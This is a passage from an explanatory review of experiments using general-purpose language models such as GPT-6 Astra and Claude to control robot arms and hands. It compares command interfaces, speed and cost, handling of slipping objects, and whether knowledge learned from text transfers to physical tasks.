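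They also compared two ways of describing a movement over eight time steps. Writing out the action for each step succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, while writing only the target and letting software fill in the path succeeded in 58.3%. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so this gap and the one in the earlier comparison are uncertain. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 39 points for the earlier gap and from 1 to 36 for this one. Other studies found similar differences at the bottom of the scale, but not at the top.

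| Study | More detailed commands | Less detailed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Joint angles without inverse kinematics: 20.0% | Joint angles with inverse kinematics: 43.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Every step of a movement: 40.0% | The target only: 58.3% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, RoboDojo | Joint angles: 9.7% | Hand positions: 15.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, RoboDojo | Hand positions: 34.7 points out of 100 | Named skills: 34.6 points |
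| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, robot with fingered hands | No ready-made grasps: 0 of 3 | Grasps written by a person: 3 of 3 |

The full Embo-Harness system succeeded in 83.3% of attempts on a larger set of 120 tasks. That rate can't be fairly compared with the 20.0% or the 40.0%, because the full system also had sharper images, had more time to reason and used a VLA.

Inverse kinematics is an exact calculation that software does quickly, so there is little to gain from having a language model guess the answer. When Wu and colleagues asked for joint angles and let the model write code, it often wrote a program to calculate them, and generated the angles directly only about 30% of the time.

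Named skills are the closest of these interfaces to a text game's commands. Those in the JustRUA tests included "pick", "handover" and "adjust view", and the model used them in most of its calls. It did just as well with hand positions alone, and scored 38.0 with them once the harness stopped each movement after 20 steps. The skills mainly led the robot to move its cameras more than three times as often and drop more objects. But Wang and colleagues built the skills from the same hand movements, without new control software, so the result shows that naming and bundling movements didn't help. A skill that grasped more reliably than the model could might well have helped.

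A gripper needs only a position, an angle and an opening, but a hand with many joints can close around a bottle in many ways. On the robot with fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra didn't complete a grasp until a person had written the finger movements. Three attempts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the best level of detail depends on the body as well as the model.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses intermediate commands, such as "move forward by 12.20mm". With a small, fast model, it succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on the unaltered LIBERO-PRO tasks. Replacing that model with GPT-6 Sol, while keeping the same commands, raised the success rate to 83.3%.

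A model can also leave the movement to a VLA and describe the goal in words, as in the systems covered earlier. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% of attempts when it wrote hand positions itself, but in only 5.8% when it just set subgoals for the VLA π0.5. Its success rate reached as much as 25.8% when it could see and change π0.5's proposed movements before the robot acted. Wu and colleagues also found that letting the model choose when to hand over to a VLA reduced success from 90.0% to 58.3%, because it handed over most actions even when the VLA was unreliable. Letting it edit the VLA's proposals raised success to 96.7%. The VLA was useful when the model could correct the geometry of its movements, which a written subgoal doesn't allow.

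### Speed and cost

Most of these scores depend on the simulator pausing the physics while the model generates its response. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a simulation of a robot walking for 30 seconds that took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total.

Language models are also slow at controlling robot arms. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that standard RoboDojo episodes contain between 8 and 76 seconds of commanded movement but take 55 minutes of computation on average. On a real humanoid, one manipulation attempt took more than an hour, about 90% of which was deliberation.

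Each attempt is also expensive, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every decision. JustRUA's final version costs at least $12.53 per episode, compared with $4.94 before the researchers added finger readings, distances and code to the harness. VIA usually costs a few dollars per successful episode. A person could currently put three tubes in a rack for much less, though model prices may fall quickly.

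More time increases success in simulation. GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. A real robot allows fewer extra attempts. A gripper triggered a protective stop when it touched the table while folding thin cloth. One robot's finger motor reached 62 °C after repeated grasps, and another robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers.

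### Contact and slipping objects

Large models react to a slipping object even more slowly than the planner described earlier, which writes a command every second. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 8.7 seconds per question, while the small model that MotorMind normally uses took 0.28 seconds. The small model could answer once before the falling glass in the earlier example hit the floor. But MotorMind can cancel only the commands that are still waiting, so the robot would finish its current movement first. The small model also chose the next action correctly 36% of the time, compared with 60% for Astra.

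One way around this is for the model to write a program that reacts on its own. To open a drawer, OpenRUA's agent wrote a program that pulled in short bursts and measured the gap between the robot's fingers after each one. The program stopped pulling if the gap fell below 8 mm, which meant that the handle had slipped out, or if the drawer stopped moving. The agent wrote programs with some feedback of this kind in about half of the episodes on CaP-Bench and LIBERO-PRO. These programs can respond much faster than the model can, but only to problems that the model wrote them to handle.

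Agents also do not reliably notice when they have lost an object. In the AgentRoboCritic data, 9.5% of grasp failures were actions in which the agent kept making lifting or carrying motions with a gripper that was already empty.

Position commands also don't specify force. Zhang and Deng describe an established remedy called impedance control, in which a fast controller makes the arm behave like a spring of a chosen stiffness. The planner could choose a low stiffness for a delicate surface and leave the rest to the controller, but few learned policies do this.

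Slow reactions also matter in tasks without sudden movement. In a simulated apartment where time kept running, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. Deciding took 8 seconds, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. The model also put milk in the refrigerator and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit.

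### Where the ability comes from

These results may show that knowledge gained largely outside robotics transfers to bodies. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no further training on robot data, and many of the tests provided no demonstrations either. Stronger general models also did better with the same robot software, a difference that is hard to attribute to anything the researchers taught the robot. On the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, for example, OpenRUA succeeded in 24.0% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5 and 72.5% with Claude Opus 5.

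GPT-6 Astra's movements also suggest that it isn't just repeating what VLAs learn. Wu and colleagues found that it turned the robot's hand much more slowly than π0.5 did and followed more varied paths, though they note that differences in how the two systems carry out movements could explain part of this. In a small trial in *VICTR* (2026), Astra always identified the right objects and made sensible progress without demonstrations, but policies trained for the robot were still better at physical execution.

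The other reading is that these models are weak evidence about text, because they look at images and their success depends heavily on how well they can see. In the Embo-Harness tests, removing the wrist camera reduced success from 65.0% to 30.0%, and larger images raised it from 65.0% to 83.3%. Even with the larger images, the model misjudged an object's position by 9 cm on average, which is why it so often needs a second or third attempt. In the JustRUA tests, adding estimated distances reduced empty grasps from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. The estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they put near and far objects in the right order.

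The text these models write also differs from a text game's commands. "Left gripper to x = −0.232, y = −0.024" specifies a point in space, which "take tube" leaves out. The model needs geometry to write it, and may have learned that geometry from pictures, 3D software, robotics code or recordings of robots. Outside researchers can't inspect the training data of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so "without robot training" in these papers means only that the researchers added none.

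In one direct test of what a written account of a task can teach a robot, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a successful demonstration of each task, either as 16 pictures or as text listing the arms' positions and commands. In one task, the robot has to turn over a tile and add it to a row, which one arm can't do alone. Without a demonstration, the model never passed the tile to the other arm. It worked out the handover from the pictures and also from the text, where the coordinates showed one hand opening where the other later closed. In both cases it then knocked over the row of tiles and scored nothing.

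Over the whole evaluation, the model scored 35.2 with text demonstrations, 39.9 with pictures and 38.0 with no demonstration, so neither kind of demonstration made a clear difference. The tile task shows that a written record can correct a robot's plan, but not that text alone is enough, because the model still used its cameras to find the tile.

Giving GPT-6 Astra a written list of object positions instead of images would show how much it relies on its cameras during a task. Astra had already learned from images before the test, so finding out what a model can learn from text alone would require a capable model trained only on text, which none of these experiments used.
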